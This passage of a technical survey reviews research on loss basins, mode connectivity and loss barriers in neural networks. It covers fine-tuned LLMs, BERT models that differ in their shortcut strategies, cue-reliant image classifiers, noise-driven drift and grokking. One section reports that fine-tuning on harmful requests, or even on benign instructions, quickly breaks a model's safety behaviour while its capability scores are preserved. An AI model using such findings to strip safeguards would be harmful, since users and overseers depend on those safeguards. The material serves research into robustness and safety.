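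The comparison is also not well controlled, because the models differ in training data and algorithm as well as random seed, and one of the supervised models was already weak. Wu and colleagues also report the same two averaged scores, 55.64% and 47.34%, for two different pairs of smaller models, which suggests a mistake in at least one case. The 7B result is a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning models share a basin, but it doesn't prove that they generally end up in separate ones.

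Other merging results are mixed. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks done through apps. The performance of merged specialists was statistically indistinguishable from that of one model trained on all their tasks, although the test was too noisy to detect differences of one or two tasks. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) studied agents for coding, tool use and tracking information in long inputs, and judged existing merging methods poorly suited to these agents.

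Within a single run, the weights seem to move in a fairly straight line. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) fitted straight lines to the changes in weights during reinforcement learning, for models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The fits explained more than 70% of the variation in every setting. This doesn't establish that the end points of two runs are connected, because the weights could still move in different directions in each run.

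A more direct test would repeat the branching experiment by training several copies of one model on the same reward with different seeds, then measuring the reward along the straight lines between their weights. Ren and colleagues merge models trained on different tasks, and Wu and colleagues merge models trained with different recipes, so neither study isolates the effect of the seed.

### How far fine-tuning moves a language model

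Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, use "basin" differently, to mean the region around a single model in which random changes to the weights leave its benchmark scores almost unchanged. They add increasingly strong random noise to every weight to see when the scores collapse.

For Qwen2.5-7B, they put the edge at noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.003 per weight. Across n weights, such noise moves the model a distance of about σ√n, which is 251 for this model. The table compares this distance with the distances between actual models.

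| Start | End | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | after training on harmful requests | 0.071 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | after training on Alpaca, a set of instructions, at a low learning rate | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | after the same at about three times that rate | 3.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | its version before instruction training | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | its version for very long texts | 152 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | a model trained on DeepSeek's answers | 359 |
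| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,821 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that common fine-tuning stays inside the basin. Most of their figures support this, but the model trained on DeepSeek's answers is clearly beyond the radius. The edge also depends on the ability being tested. Math and general knowledge scores didn't change up to σ = 0.0015. The coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.80 at σ = 0.003 and to zero at σ = 0.006.

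These regions are flat only in benchmark scores, which count each answer as right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues used a measure based on probabilities, it changed smoothly. A model can therefore stay in a basin, as they define it, while its loss rises.

A distance below 251 doesn't ensure safety either, because fine-tuning doesn't move in a random direction. A random direction in a space with billions of dimensions will almost certainly miss the few that do the most damage. Chen and colleagues searched for those directions and found that even a short move along them ruined every score.

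They also prove a guarantee that holds for all directions, but it covers only tiny moves. If a model with added noise of strength σ scores p, then after its weights move a distance d, the noisy model still scores at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed score is 61% after a move of 0.003 and only 2% after a move of 0.01. Every distance in the table is larger than that.

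Wider basins seem to help in practice. The basin of Qwen2.5-32B was nearly twice as wide as that of the 7B model. Chen and colleagues also widened the basin of a small GPT-2 model by adding noise to its weights at every step of pretraining. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, its loss on text like its pretraining data was 3.37, compared with 3.49 for a model pretrained without the noise.

### A basin for the task need not be a basin for safety

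Most tests on fine-tuned models measure loss or accuracy on the task used for fine-tuning, and some add shifted images or a second task. If two models are connected on math problems, for instance, the networks between them solve those problems well. They could still differ in how often they lie, refuse dangerous requests or exploit a flawed test, because the math loss doesn't measure these behaviors.

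Chen and colleagues' measurements suggest that such behaviors can fail at a different noise level from general knowledge. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, safety scores withstood about as much random noise in the weights as general knowledge did. In a Mistral model of similar size, safety collapsed with much less noise. Testing only general knowledge on the Mistral model would therefore overestimate how far its weights could move before safety collapsed.

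These behaviors can differ even more when the weights move in a direction given by fine-tuning. When Chen and colleagues moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B in the direction given by ten steps of training on harmful requests, the model's safeguards quickly failed, but its scores on math, coding and general knowledge did not drop. In the direction given by training on insecure code, the region where the model stayed safe was also narrower, but the region where it kept its general knowledge was not.

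Harmless data can have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Qi and colleagues in which one pass through the Alpaca instructions raised GPT-3.5's rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8%. In the same work, five passes over ten harmful examples raised the rate to 88.8%.

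## Do loss barriers separate different strategies?

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks whose strategies nobody had checked, but two studies from 2022 compared networks known to differ in strategy. Juneja and colleagues used fine-tuned language models that had diverged by chance, and Lubana and colleagues trained image classifiers to rely on a cue they had added to the images.

### BERT models that differ only in their seed

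Juneja and colleagues analyzed 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned on MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The models all started from the same pretrained checkpoint and used the same settings. They differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the data and the initial weights of the output layer added for the task.

A model can do well on MNLI by checking whether two sentences share words. "The cat was scared by the dog" follows from "The dog scared the cat". "The dog was scared by the cat" doesn't, although it contains the same words. HANS is a diagnostic set of sentence pairs for which such rules give the wrong answer. It covers three rules:

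- **Word overlap:** the second sentence follows if all its words appear in the first.
- **Subsequence:** it follows if it is an unbroken run of words from the first. "The dog near the cat barked" contains "the cat barked", which doesn't follow.
- **Constituent:** it follows if it is a complete grammatical unit of the first. "If the dog barked, the cat ran" contains "the dog barked", which doesn't follow either.

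A model needs some grasp of grammar to apply the constituent rule, but it can apply the word-overlap rule to an unordered list of words. The HANS scores below cover only pairs in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. A model that always applies the rule scores 0%, and one that guesses scores about 50%.

Juneja and colleagues also fine-tuned 100 BERT models on QQP, a dataset of 400,000 question pairs, to predict whether the two questions in each pair mean the same thing. The matching diagnostic set, PAWS-QQP, contains pairs with the same words in a different order, which often changes the meaning. They trained a third group of 48 models on the CoLA dataset to judge whether sentences are grammatical.

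They measured the loss on 512 ordinary examples at steps of one tenth along the straight line between each pair of models trained on the same task. From these losses they computed the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any part of the line, and grouped the models with a clustering algorithm that used no diagnostic data. The table gives the average scores of the two clusters for each task. F1 and the Matthews coefficient measure classification quality, and a perfect score on either is 1.

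| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary examples (accuracy) | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| HANS, word overlap (accuracy) | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP, ordinary examples (F1) | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| PAWS-QQP (F1) | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, same sources as training (Matthews) | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA, other sources (Matthews) | 0.537 | 0.576 |

On MNLI, the smaller cluster contained 12 models. Word overlap almost always misled them, but they tended to do better than the others on the constituent pairs. This fits a model that ignores grammar, since a rule about grammatical units requires grammar. Juneja and colleagues therefore describe the larger cluster as syntax-aware and the smaller one as syntax-unaware. When they compared the five best and five worst models on word overlap, the straight lines between models in the same group had low loss on ordinary MNLI examples, while those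 between models in different groups had barriers.

However, the barriers separate two imperfect strategies, neither of which is the intended solution. Models in the larger cluster still scored 30% on average, which is worse than guessing, and they followed their own faulty rule about grammatical units.

Along the line between two models from the word-overlap cluster, the loss on HANS fell towards the middle. That basin therefore contains networks that generalize somewhat better than the ones training produced, although a lower loss there didn't always mean higher accuracy.

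### Sharpness, trapped runs and neuron order

Juneja and colleagues measured sharpness as the largest relative rise in loss within a tiny box around the weights. It predicted HANS accuracy much less well than the clusters did, which is evidence against the idea that the word-overlap models simply sit in sharper minima. The plain loss barrier was also a weaker predictor than the convexity gap. Clusters based on the barrier gave a correlation of −0.49 with HANS accuracy, while the convexity gap gave −0.65 even with half as many examples, and a stronger correlation with all 512.

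Convexity gaps measured on the training data also predicted HANS accuracy. In principle, developers could therefore look for a split between strategies without a diagnostic set, but they would still need one to find out what the strategies are.

To see whether the weaker models just needed more training, Juneja and colleagues computed the QQP clusters at three stages of fine-tuning. Some models near the boundary moved towards the larger cluster, but models near the center of either cluster moved closer to that center, so they became more firmly separated. These runs lasted only three passes through the data, so they show that models stay trapped only for the length of an ordinary fine-tuning run.

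Neuron order probably doesn't explain the barriers. Juneja and colleagues applied the methods from *Git Re-Basin* to the neurons within each attention head and found no better ordering than the one the models already had, as one would expect of copies of one checkpoint. They acknowledge that their search may have missed a better ordering, and it didn't cover the rotations that Li and Shen later used to match larger transformers.

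### Other explanations for the clusters

The clusters also differ in general quality. On QQP, their average scores are seven standard deviations apart on ordinary examples but only 2.4 apart on the diagnostic set, PAWS-QQP. The diagnostic difference is also small in absolute terms, at 0.012 in F1. The QQP clusters may therefore separate better models from worse ones, and Juneja and colleagues concede that PAWS may not capture the real difference between the clusters.

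The case is stronger for MNLI. There too, the cluster averages are further apart on ordinary examples (2.5 standard deviations) than on HANS (1.9). But the weaker cluster did better on the constituent pairs, which is hard to explain by general quality but can be explained by a difference in strategy.

Distance between the models' weights is harder to rule out as an explanation, because clusters based on it predicted HANS accuracy about as well as those based on the convexity gap. In the two-unit network, the barrier between two solutions on the circle grows with the angle between them, so models whose weights are further apart can be expected to have higher barriers as well as larger differences in behavior. Juneja and colleagues found that barriers rose less steeply with distance within clusters than between them, which suggests that distance isn't the whole explanation, though the division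 wasn't sharp.

The pattern also depends on the dataset, the model and the training method. On CoLA, one model out of 48 accounted for all the large gaps, and it generalized best to sentences from other sources. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but longer pretraining, showed no clear clusters on MNLI and did better than BERT on HANS. The clusters also disappeared when Juneja and colleagues trained BERT's new output layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network.

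All of these barriers are along straight lines between models. Using Garipov and colleagues' method, Juneja and colleagues easily found a curved path between a word-overlap model and a better one, with nearly constant MNLI loss. The two models are in different basins but the same component of the low-loss set. Loss on the HANS diagnostic set peaked along the curve, so the path passes through networks that do well on MNLI but poorly on HANS.

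### A definition of strategy based on interventions

Lubana and colleagues give a formal definition of what it means for two networks to use the same strategy, which they call mechanistic similarity. They treat each image as the product of separate factors z₁, …, z_m, such as the object's shape and the background. An intervention on factor i replaces z_i with a random value and leaves the other factors alone. A network with weights θ is invariant to this intervention if its loss stays the same:

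L(θ; D) = average over α of L(θ; D with z_i set to α).

Let I(θ) be the set of interventions to which the network with parameters θ is invariant. Two networks are mechanistically similar if I(θ_A) = I(θ_B). A classifier that uses only shape is invariant to changes of background but not of shape, and the opposite is true of a classifier that uses only the background, so the two are dissimilar.

The definition is coarse. A network that relies 90% on shape and 10% on background counts as similar to one with the proportions reversed, because neither network is invariant to changes in shape or background. The result also depends on which factors the researchers list, because two networks can agree on every listed factor and differ on one that nobody thought of.

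Testing one factor at a time can also miss redundant cues. Lubana and colleagues state that a network invariant to two interventions separately is invariant to both together. Their proof requires the network to be invariant to each intervention on every input, including inputs that the other intervention has already altered. Suppose three cues always agree in the data and a network predicts the label that most of them indicate. Randomizing any one cue leaves the other two correct, so the accuracy doesn't change and the network seems to ignore all three. Randomizing two at once reveals that the network relies on them.

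### Planting a cue in the pictures

To get networks with known strategies, Lubana and colleagues added a 3-by-3-pixel box to CIFAR-10 images. The box's position depended on the class, so a network could predict the class from the box without recognizing the object. In a CIFAR-100 version, the box's color and position together encoded the class. For a third dataset, Dominoes, they paired each CIFAR-10 image with a picture of clothing whose class corresponded to the image's label.

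They evaluated each network on four versions of the test images:

1. The cue is present and agrees with the image.
2. The cue is absent.
3. The cue is random, so it usually disagrees with the image. The correct label is the image's.
4. The image is random, and the correct label is the one the cue points to.

Networks usually learn simple features more readily than complex ones, and the box is much simpler than the shape of a cat. Networks trained on data in which the box was strongly linked to the label relied on the box, while those trained on ordinary images did equally well with or without it.

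Lubana and colleagues then looked for paths between a cue-reliant and a cue-free network, using VGG-13 and ResNet-18. They connected the two with a smooth curve of the kind Garipov and colleagues introduced, and the networks along it classified images with boxes well. The straight line between them had a loss barrier, even after activation matching. On the test versions with a random cue or a random image, performance changed along the curve because the strategy has to change somewhere between its ends.

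The curve is the more informative of these results because it shows that two solutions with deliberately different strategies can lie in one component. The connectivity experiments on ordinary training runs could not show this. The barrier on the straight line is weak evidence about strategy, because independently trained networks of this kind usually have one. Jordan and colleagues, for example, found a large barrier between two matched ordinary ResNet-18 networks until they corrected the collapse in variance.

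Answering this requires a comparison with pairs of networks that share a strategy. Lubana and colleagues report such a comparison for small networks with one hidden layer and artificial data. Two networks that relied on the same complicated feature became linearly connected after matching, while a network that relied on a simple feature could not be connected to them.

### The learning rate decides whether fine-tuning changes the strategy

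Fine-tuning experiments avoid the problem of independent starts, since both networks come from the same weights. Lubana and colleagues trained networks on images with boxes, then fine-tuned them for 100 passes over images without boxes, using several initial learning rates.

With a low or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on the box whenever one was present. With a high learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network stopped using the box. A barrier appeared even at a low rate when the box had matched the label in every training image. The original network had then learned nothing useful about the objects, so the network had to learn a new strategy during fine-tuning.

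The barrier and the change of strategy therefore appeared together. But a higher learning rate also moves the weights further, which could produce both without either causing the other. Distance raises the same problem for the BERT clusters. A better test would compare fine-tuned networks at equal distances from the original, some with the old strategy and some with a new one.

### What the conjecture says and what it leaves open

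From these results, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two solutions are mechanistically dissimilar if they cannot be linearly connected, even after function-preserving changes such as reordering neurons. Equivalently, they conjecture that two solutions with the same strategy can always be linearly connected after a suitable change of this kind.

Even if a barrier indicates that two networks use different strategies, it doesn't follow that different strategies always have a barrier between them. That converse claim needs its own evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, likewise treats a barrier as a sign that two networks' mechanisms differ, but the absence of a barrier as no guarantee that they are the same. The converse matters more to someone worried about loopholes, because only it would mean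 that a barrier stands between the intended solution and every loophole.

Researchers sometimes confuse these claims. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* describes the conjecture as proved by Lubana and colleagues. Lubana and colleagues themselves write that it holds for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, but the theorem in their appendix is a special case of the converse. It states that if two networks rely on features of different complexity, no reordering of neurons can connect them linearly.

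The proof relies on activation patterns, meaning which neurons are active for which inputs. In the network it considers, every outgoing weight has the same positive value. If the output stays constant along a straight line in weight space, no neuron can switch on or off along the way, so two linearly connected solutions must have the same activation pattern on the training data. The next step, that features of different complexity require different patterns, is less rigorous. Equal positive outgoing weights also make the output a convex function of the input. One of the complex features has label 0 at −1 and at 1, but label 1 at 0. A convex function that is 0 on both sides can't be 1 in between, so this network can't compute the label from that feature alone.

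Taken literally, the conjecture has counterexamples if neurons can only be reordered. In the one-unit network, (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) compute the same function but have a high barrier between them, which reordering can't remove because there is only one neuron. Ainsworth and colleagues' hand-built pair is another counterexample. Lubana and colleagues consider only solutions that gradient descent finds, which probably excludes such cases.

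The conjecture applies to networks that cannot be connected, but experiments only show that a matching method failed to connect two networks. A measured barrier might come from different strategies, a missed match or a collapse in variance.

### Two strategies in one convex set

A model with two weights is enough to refute the converse. Let

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

where x₁ measures the shape of the animal and x₂ the background. The correct answer is y = x₁, and in the training data x₁ and x₂ are always equal. The model's output on training data is then (w₁ + w₂)x₁, and the squared error averages

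L = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² · (average of x₁²).

Every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 has zero loss. The pure shape strategy (1, 0) and the pure background strategy (0, 1) are both on this line, and so is every weighted average of them, (1−λ, λ). For any threshold, the low-loss set is a convex strip around the line. The two strategies are therefore in the same basin under every definition based on weighted averages.

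The difference appears only on shifted data. Suppose x₁ is 1 or −1 and the background now always indicates the wrong class, so x₂ = −x₁. With weights (1−λ, λ), the output is (1 − 2λ)x₁ and the squared error is 4λ². The error rises from 0 when the model uses only shape (λ = 0) to 4 when it uses only background (λ = 1), while the training loss stays at zero.

A few exceptions in the training data don't create a barrier either. If the background indicates the wrong label in 5% of the examples, the training loss at (1−λ, λ) is 0.05 × 4λ² = 0.2λ². Only the shape strategy (λ = 0) now has zero training loss, but the loss falls steadily along the line from the background strategy (λ = 1) to it.

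Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that linear models are an exception, but call such cases primarily theoretical. They argue that gradient descent will learn to use both features if they are equally simple, so training would not produce two networks that each use only one. This is plausible for a single dataset, and in the linear model, descent from (0, 0) does end at (½, ½). But training on different datasets can produce models that each use only one feature. Training leads to (1, 0) if the background varies independently of the animal, and to (0, 1) if the shape measurement is random while the background predicts the label. Both models fit the original data, with no barrier between them.

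The exception also covers some deep networks. Suppose two classifiers have identical hidden layers, which compute features for both shape and background, and differ only in the weights of the output layer. Squared error and the usual classification loss are convex functions of those weights, so there can be no barrier between the two classifiers, even if one output layer uses only the shape features and the other only the background features. This applies when developers freeze a pretrained network and train a new output layer.

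This may also be why the BERT clusters disappeared when Juneja and colleagues trained the output layer first. They point out that this stage is a convex problem, so every run begins full fine-tuning with about the same weights. More generally, when fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network's outputs change almost linearly with them, a convex loss allows almost no barrier between runs, even though small differences in their weights can produce different strategies.

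### Repairing a network by creating a barrier

Lubana and colleagues turned their conjecture into a repair method called connectivity-based fine-tuning. It starts from a network θ_C that relies on the cue and needs a small set of clean images without it. The new weights θ minimize the sum of three terms:

1. The ordinary loss on the clean images.
2. A barrier term. The program picks a random point on the straight line from θ to θ_C, usually near the middle, and measures its loss on images with the cue. The term is the difference between this loss and 1, so it pushes the loss on the line up to 1.
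3. An invariance term. For each class, it penalizes the squared distance between the average activations in the last hidden layer for images with the cue and for clean images.

The second term pushes the network away from its old strategy, and the third makes the new strategy insensitive to the cue. In the tests, the original networks trained on 47,500 images, and the repair used 2,500 clean ones. The table gives test accuracy in percent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 when 60% of the original training images had a box.

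| Method | No box | Box agrees | Box random | Image random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, low learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| New output layer only | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| New output layer, then whole network | 70.6 | 88.1 | 21.0 | 70.7 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |

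A network that ignores the box should score about the same in the first three columns and about 10%, the accuracy of random guessing, in the last. After ordinary fine-tuning on clean images, the network recognized objects fairly well when there was no box, but it also scored 83.4% when the image was random and only the box was informative. Connectivity-based fine-tuning reduced the latter score to 8.75% and lowered accuracy on images without a box by 1.6 points. A new network trained on the 2,500 clean images alone scored only 47.5%.

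The two-weight model may explain why clean images failed to remove the old strategy. If a model that uses the background strategy, (0, 1), is fine-tuned on data with no background signal (x₂ = 0), the loss no longer depends on w₂, so training raises w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ unchanged. The resulting model, (1, 1), fits clean data perfectly but still responds to the background when it returns. If x₂ instead varies at random, every error it causes pushes w₂ towards zero, and training ends at (1, 0). Roder and Schweighofer's approach of pasting birds onto other backgrounds corresponds to this second case.

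The barrier contributes more to the repair on some datasets than on others. Lubana and colleagues removed each term in turn. The table shows accuracy on random images (lower is better) for networks trained on data with the cue in 70% of images.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 78.6 | 89.8 |
| Without the barrier term | 18.6 | 88.9 |
| Without the invariance term | 8.3 | 25.5 |
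| All terms | 8.6 | 21.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the invariance term alone removed most of the reliance on the box, though the network still did better with a helpful box than without one. On CIFAR-100, the invariance term barely helped without the barrier term.

A barrier doesn't determine which new strategy the network adopts. On Dominoes, without the invariance term, accuracy was 74.6% on images without the cue and 28.2% when a correct cue was present. The network had learned to avoid the class that the cue indicated, which raises the loss on cue images as the barrier term requires, but it still relied on the cue. Because the method doesn't match neurons, a network could in principle satisfy the barrier term without changing its behavior, by moving to a copy of θ_C with the neurons reordered. Short fine-tuning is unlikely to reorder them in this way.

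Even the full method does not completely remove the network's reliance on the cue on the harder dataset, CIFAR-100. With the cue in 60% of training images, the repaired network scored 65.0% when the cue agreed with the image and 36.4% when it was random. The method also requires developers to know the cue and to have examples with and without it, so it cannot correct reliance on a cue they have not noticed.

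### How much width a curved path needs

The curved paths in these experiments were measured, but Lubana and colleagues also state a general result that, with enough spare neurons, a continuous low-loss path joins any two solutions, however different their strategies. They call this requirement mild and say one additional neuron per layer is enough, but the theorem they cite does not support that claim.

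That theorem comes from *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021). It connects only the reordered copies of one minimal solution. Every network in the connected set computes the same function, so the set can't contain both a shape strategy and a background strategy.

Şimşek and colleagues show that this set contains every zero-loss solution for networks with one hidden layer and certain smooth activation functions, but they assume data covering the whole input space. With such data, shape and background would indicate different labels for some training examples, and only one function would fit them all. This assumption therefore excludes different strategies, although Lubana and colleagues argue that the distribution of the data plays no role in the proof. For finite datasets, Şimşek and colleagues point to an example by Kuditipudi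 and colleagues in which a ReLU network with spare neurons has isolated solutions.

Nguyen's theorem covers solutions with different strategies, because it makes no assumption about how a network fits its data. But the theorem requires certain widths and architectures, so the general claim is proved only for some very wide networks, not for the ResNet-18 in the experiments.

Much less width is enough if the network has room for both strategies side by side. For example, a network might have one hidden layer of 100 neurons, with a shape solution that can drop to 60 neurons and a background solution that can drop to 40, both while the loss stays low. Kuditipudi and colleagues' construction then connects the two solutions through the 40 neurons that the shape solution no longer uses.

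In the middle of this path, the network outputs (1−λ)f_shape + λf_background. A curved low-loss path can therefore connect two solutions that use different strategies, provided both can leave enough neurons free.

### Evidence since 2025

No one seems to have directly replicated either study since 2025. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still presented the link between barriers and strategies as a conjecture and relied on the original experiments for it. The central results therefore come from BERT models and small image classifiers, with no equivalent test on a current language model.

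The closest recent work, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), tests whether solutions with the same behavior are connected. It compares pairs of trained states of one model that follow the same rule but come from different seeds, across 18 language models and five rules. At the worst point on the straight line between two such states, the model typically kept 98% of its gain from training. It kept 90% for a cipher and 94% for a lookup task. The states were connected even when their directions of change had only about a sixth in common.

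The two states were still connected when they came from different kinds of training. In 11 models and three languages, one state had learned from translated answers and the other from the model's own behavior under a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. The worst point between them again kept a median of 98% of the gain.

These results agree with the conjecture's prediction that models with the same strategy are connected, assuming that models following the same rule share a strategy. They don't test whether barriers separate models with different strategies, because none of the comparisons pairs an intended solution with a loophole. One could test this by fine-tuning one copy of a checkpoint towards each solution, confirming that the two models differ on inputs where the solutions disagree, and comparing the barrier between them with the barriers between runs that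 share a strategy and have moved equally far.

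## Can training travel along a low-loss path?

A low-loss path can exist without training following it, because training, unlike a path-finding program, is not given an endpoint to reach. Each step uses only the gradient of the loss on one batch, and on a nearly flat stretch this gradient gives little indication of which way to move.

Training can get from one point to another even when the straight line between them crosses a loss barrier. Gotmare and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network with a learning rate that repeatedly fell and then jumped back up. They found a clear barrier on the straight line between the weights after 70 passes through the data and those after 150, although both came from the same run. When the learning rate only fell, they found no barriers between saved copies of the network.

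Where the loss is almost flat, weaker influences determine which way the weights move: noise from random batches, weight decay, and the remaining slope.

### How noise pushes weights towards flatter ground

Picture a valley with a level floor. Let s be the position along the floor and u the distance from it, with the loss

L = ½k(s)u².

The curvature k(s) sets how steep the walls are. On the floor u is 0, so the loss and its gradient are zero at every s, and weights without noise would stay where they are. Noise of strength T keeps knocking them off the floor, which has an effect along the valley too:

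1. Descent pulls u back towards 0 at the rate k(s)u, while noise spreads it out. The average of u² therefore changes at the rate 2T − 2k(s)⟨u²⟩, where the brackets mark an average.
2. If u settles much faster than s changes, this rate is zero and ⟨u²⟩ = T/k(s). Steeper walls keep the weights closer to the floor.
3. Away from the floor, the loss also slopes along the valley. Descent moves s at the rate −½k′(s)u², where k′ is the slope of k.
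4. On average, this is −½k′(s) · T/k(s) = −(T/2) · k′(s)/k(s).

The average force points towards smaller k, where the valley is wider, and is zero when T is zero. The weights drift as if the valley floor had height (T/2) ln k(s). But the average loss is ½k(s) · T/k(s) = T/2 at every s, so measuring the loss along the valley would not reveal the force.

Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) use this model in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* to explain why training rarely follows low-loss paths. They call the force entropic because, like entropic forces in physics, it comes from random motion rather than a difference in energy, which here means loss. T is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Their printed formula omits the factor of ½, so it gives twice the correct force in the same direction. Liu, Liu and colleagues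 (2025) derive the same force with the factor included in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*.

With only one direction across the valley, the effect is mild. If s also moves at random, the weights spend time at each s in proportion to 1/√k(s), so they spend half as much time where the curvature is four times as high. But a network has many such directions, and if the curvature doubles in 1,000 of them, the time falls by a factor of 2^500, or about 10^150. Real training never runs long enough to settle into these proportions, and its noise is less regular, but the calculation shows how small increases in curvature across many directions can together make a stretch of the valley nearly impassable.

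The floor may also slope. If its height is c(s), the average force becomes −c′(s) − (T/2) · k′(s)/k(s). The first term pushes the weights downhill, but the second can cancel or outweigh it, so that they fail to descend. Liu and colleagues call this entropic trapping. Lowering the learning rate reduces T and can let the weights descend again.

### Curvature along paths between image classifiers

Di Carlo and colleagues looked for this force in real networks by training Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and connecting them with Draxler and colleagues' method. The loss was often lower along the paths than at the ends, but the curvature rose sharply away from the ends, both in its largest value in any direction and in its sum over all directions. Gotmare and colleagues had already noticed that networks on one of their curves had lower training loss than the networks at its ends but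 did worse on new images.

Di Carlo and colleagues then placed a network partway along a path and trained it with batches of 16 images and a learning rate of 0.02. After every 15 steps, they moved the weights back to the nearest point on the path. Doing this after every step would have removed the effect, since the force builds up over several noisy steps. The network drifted to the nearer end, taking longer when it started closer to the middle. The loss rises slightly near the end, so the force was strong enough to push the network uphill.

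Higher learning rates and smaller batches sped up the drift, as the valley model predicts. Adam and a version of gradient descent with momentum responded to the curvature more strongly than plain gradient descent. However, the time needed grew roughly exponentially with batch size, whereas the model predicts proportional growth for a level valley. The uphill stretch may partly explain this, because a weaker force takes much longer to overcome it.

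The experiment measures a force along one chosen path. When Di Carlo and colleagues let the network train freely, it left the path, so they haven't shown that free training would return to the same end. They acknowledge that their path-finding methods may favor certain kinds of path, and some other route between the same networks could be flatter. Part of the rise in curvature might also come from smaller weights, since averages of unrelated weights tend to be small, and shrinking the weights in a network with batch normalization can raise the curvature without changing the function.

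They also repeated Frankle and colleagues' branching experiment with ResNet-20. When the copies split late enough, the loss barrier mostly disappeared, but a bump in curvature remained on the straight line between them. ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 behaved similarly. So two copies can be linearly connected even though noise tends to keep each near its own end of the line. This may also have helped some fine-tuned BERT models settle deeper into their clusters.

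Di Carlo and colleagues suggest that such forces might stop training from drifting from solutions that generalize towards ones that overfit. They haven't tested this, and in the derivation the force points towards the flatter side whether or not the networks there generalize.

There is little evidence from language models so far. If only the slope of the valley floor mattered, training at twice the learning rate for half as many steps should end at about the same loss. Liu and colleagues tested this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, using three learning rates and giving every run the same final rate. The results were nearly the same, with lower rates doing only slightly better, which suggests that the force is weak and the valley narrows slightly as training proceeds. The runs were short, and they expect that the force could matter more later in training, when valleys may be sharper.

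### Grokking

Training sometimes moves from one kind of solution to another. The best-known example is grokking, which researchers at OpenAI first reported in small transformers learning arithmetic. One standard task is addition modulo 97, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock, so 60 + 50 gives 13. The network trains on half of the 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible sums. It soon memorizes these, getting every one right while failing on the rest. Much later, with training accuracy still near 100%, it moves to a solution that generalizes to the held-out sums.

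But training loss can keep falling while training accuracy stays constant. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) reports a run that reached 100% training accuracy after about 1,000 passes through the data, with a training loss of about 0.002. By the time accuracy on the held-out sums approached 99%, the training loss had fallen to about 0.0002. The weights were moving down a slope in the loss too gentle to see in the training accuracy. The run used no weight decay and put every training sum in each batch, so neither weight decay nor batch noise can explain the movement. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, still added some noise.

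*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains where such a slope can come from. A circuit is a group of weights that together carry out one computation. The network learns a memorizing circuit quickly and a generalizing circuit more slowly. The generalizing circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces equally confident predictions with smaller weights. Once the network has memorized the data, gradient descent can still lower the loss by strengthening the generalizing circuit and weakening the memorizing one.

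Their theory also predicted that the move from memorizing to generalizing could be reversed. They took a network that generalized perfectly and trained it further on a dataset below a critical size, and it went back to memorizing. Generalizing well therefore didn't keep the network at that solution once the training data no longer favored it.

### Weight decay, noise and slow steps

Weight decay can move a network along the zero-loss set even where the loss has no slope. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) gives an example with two weights. The model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained to add using one example, 1 + 1 = 2. Every setting with w₁ + w₂ = 2 has zero loss, but only (1, 1) adds every pair of numbers correctly. Starting from (−1, 1), training gets close to (0, 2) in about ten steps. Weight decay then takes a few hundred steps to pull the weights along the zero-loss line to (1, 1), the point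 on it nearest the origin. If the penalty is λ times the squared length of the weight vector, the difference w₂ − w₁ shrinks at the rate 2λ, so halving λ doubles the travel time.

Musat proves a more general version for smooth networks trained with squared error in infinitesimal steps. With a small enough λ, the weights stay as close to the zero-loss set as one likes. Near that set, the loss gradient is almost perpendicular to it, so weight decay determines the movement along it. In small networks learning modular addition, the updates matched the predicted direction best during the grokking stage.

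*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) measured how long grokking took in 384 training setups. In the fitted formula, doubling weight decay shortens the time by about 36%, less than the 50% that Musat's two-weight example would suggest. Doubling the data shortens it by about 75%.

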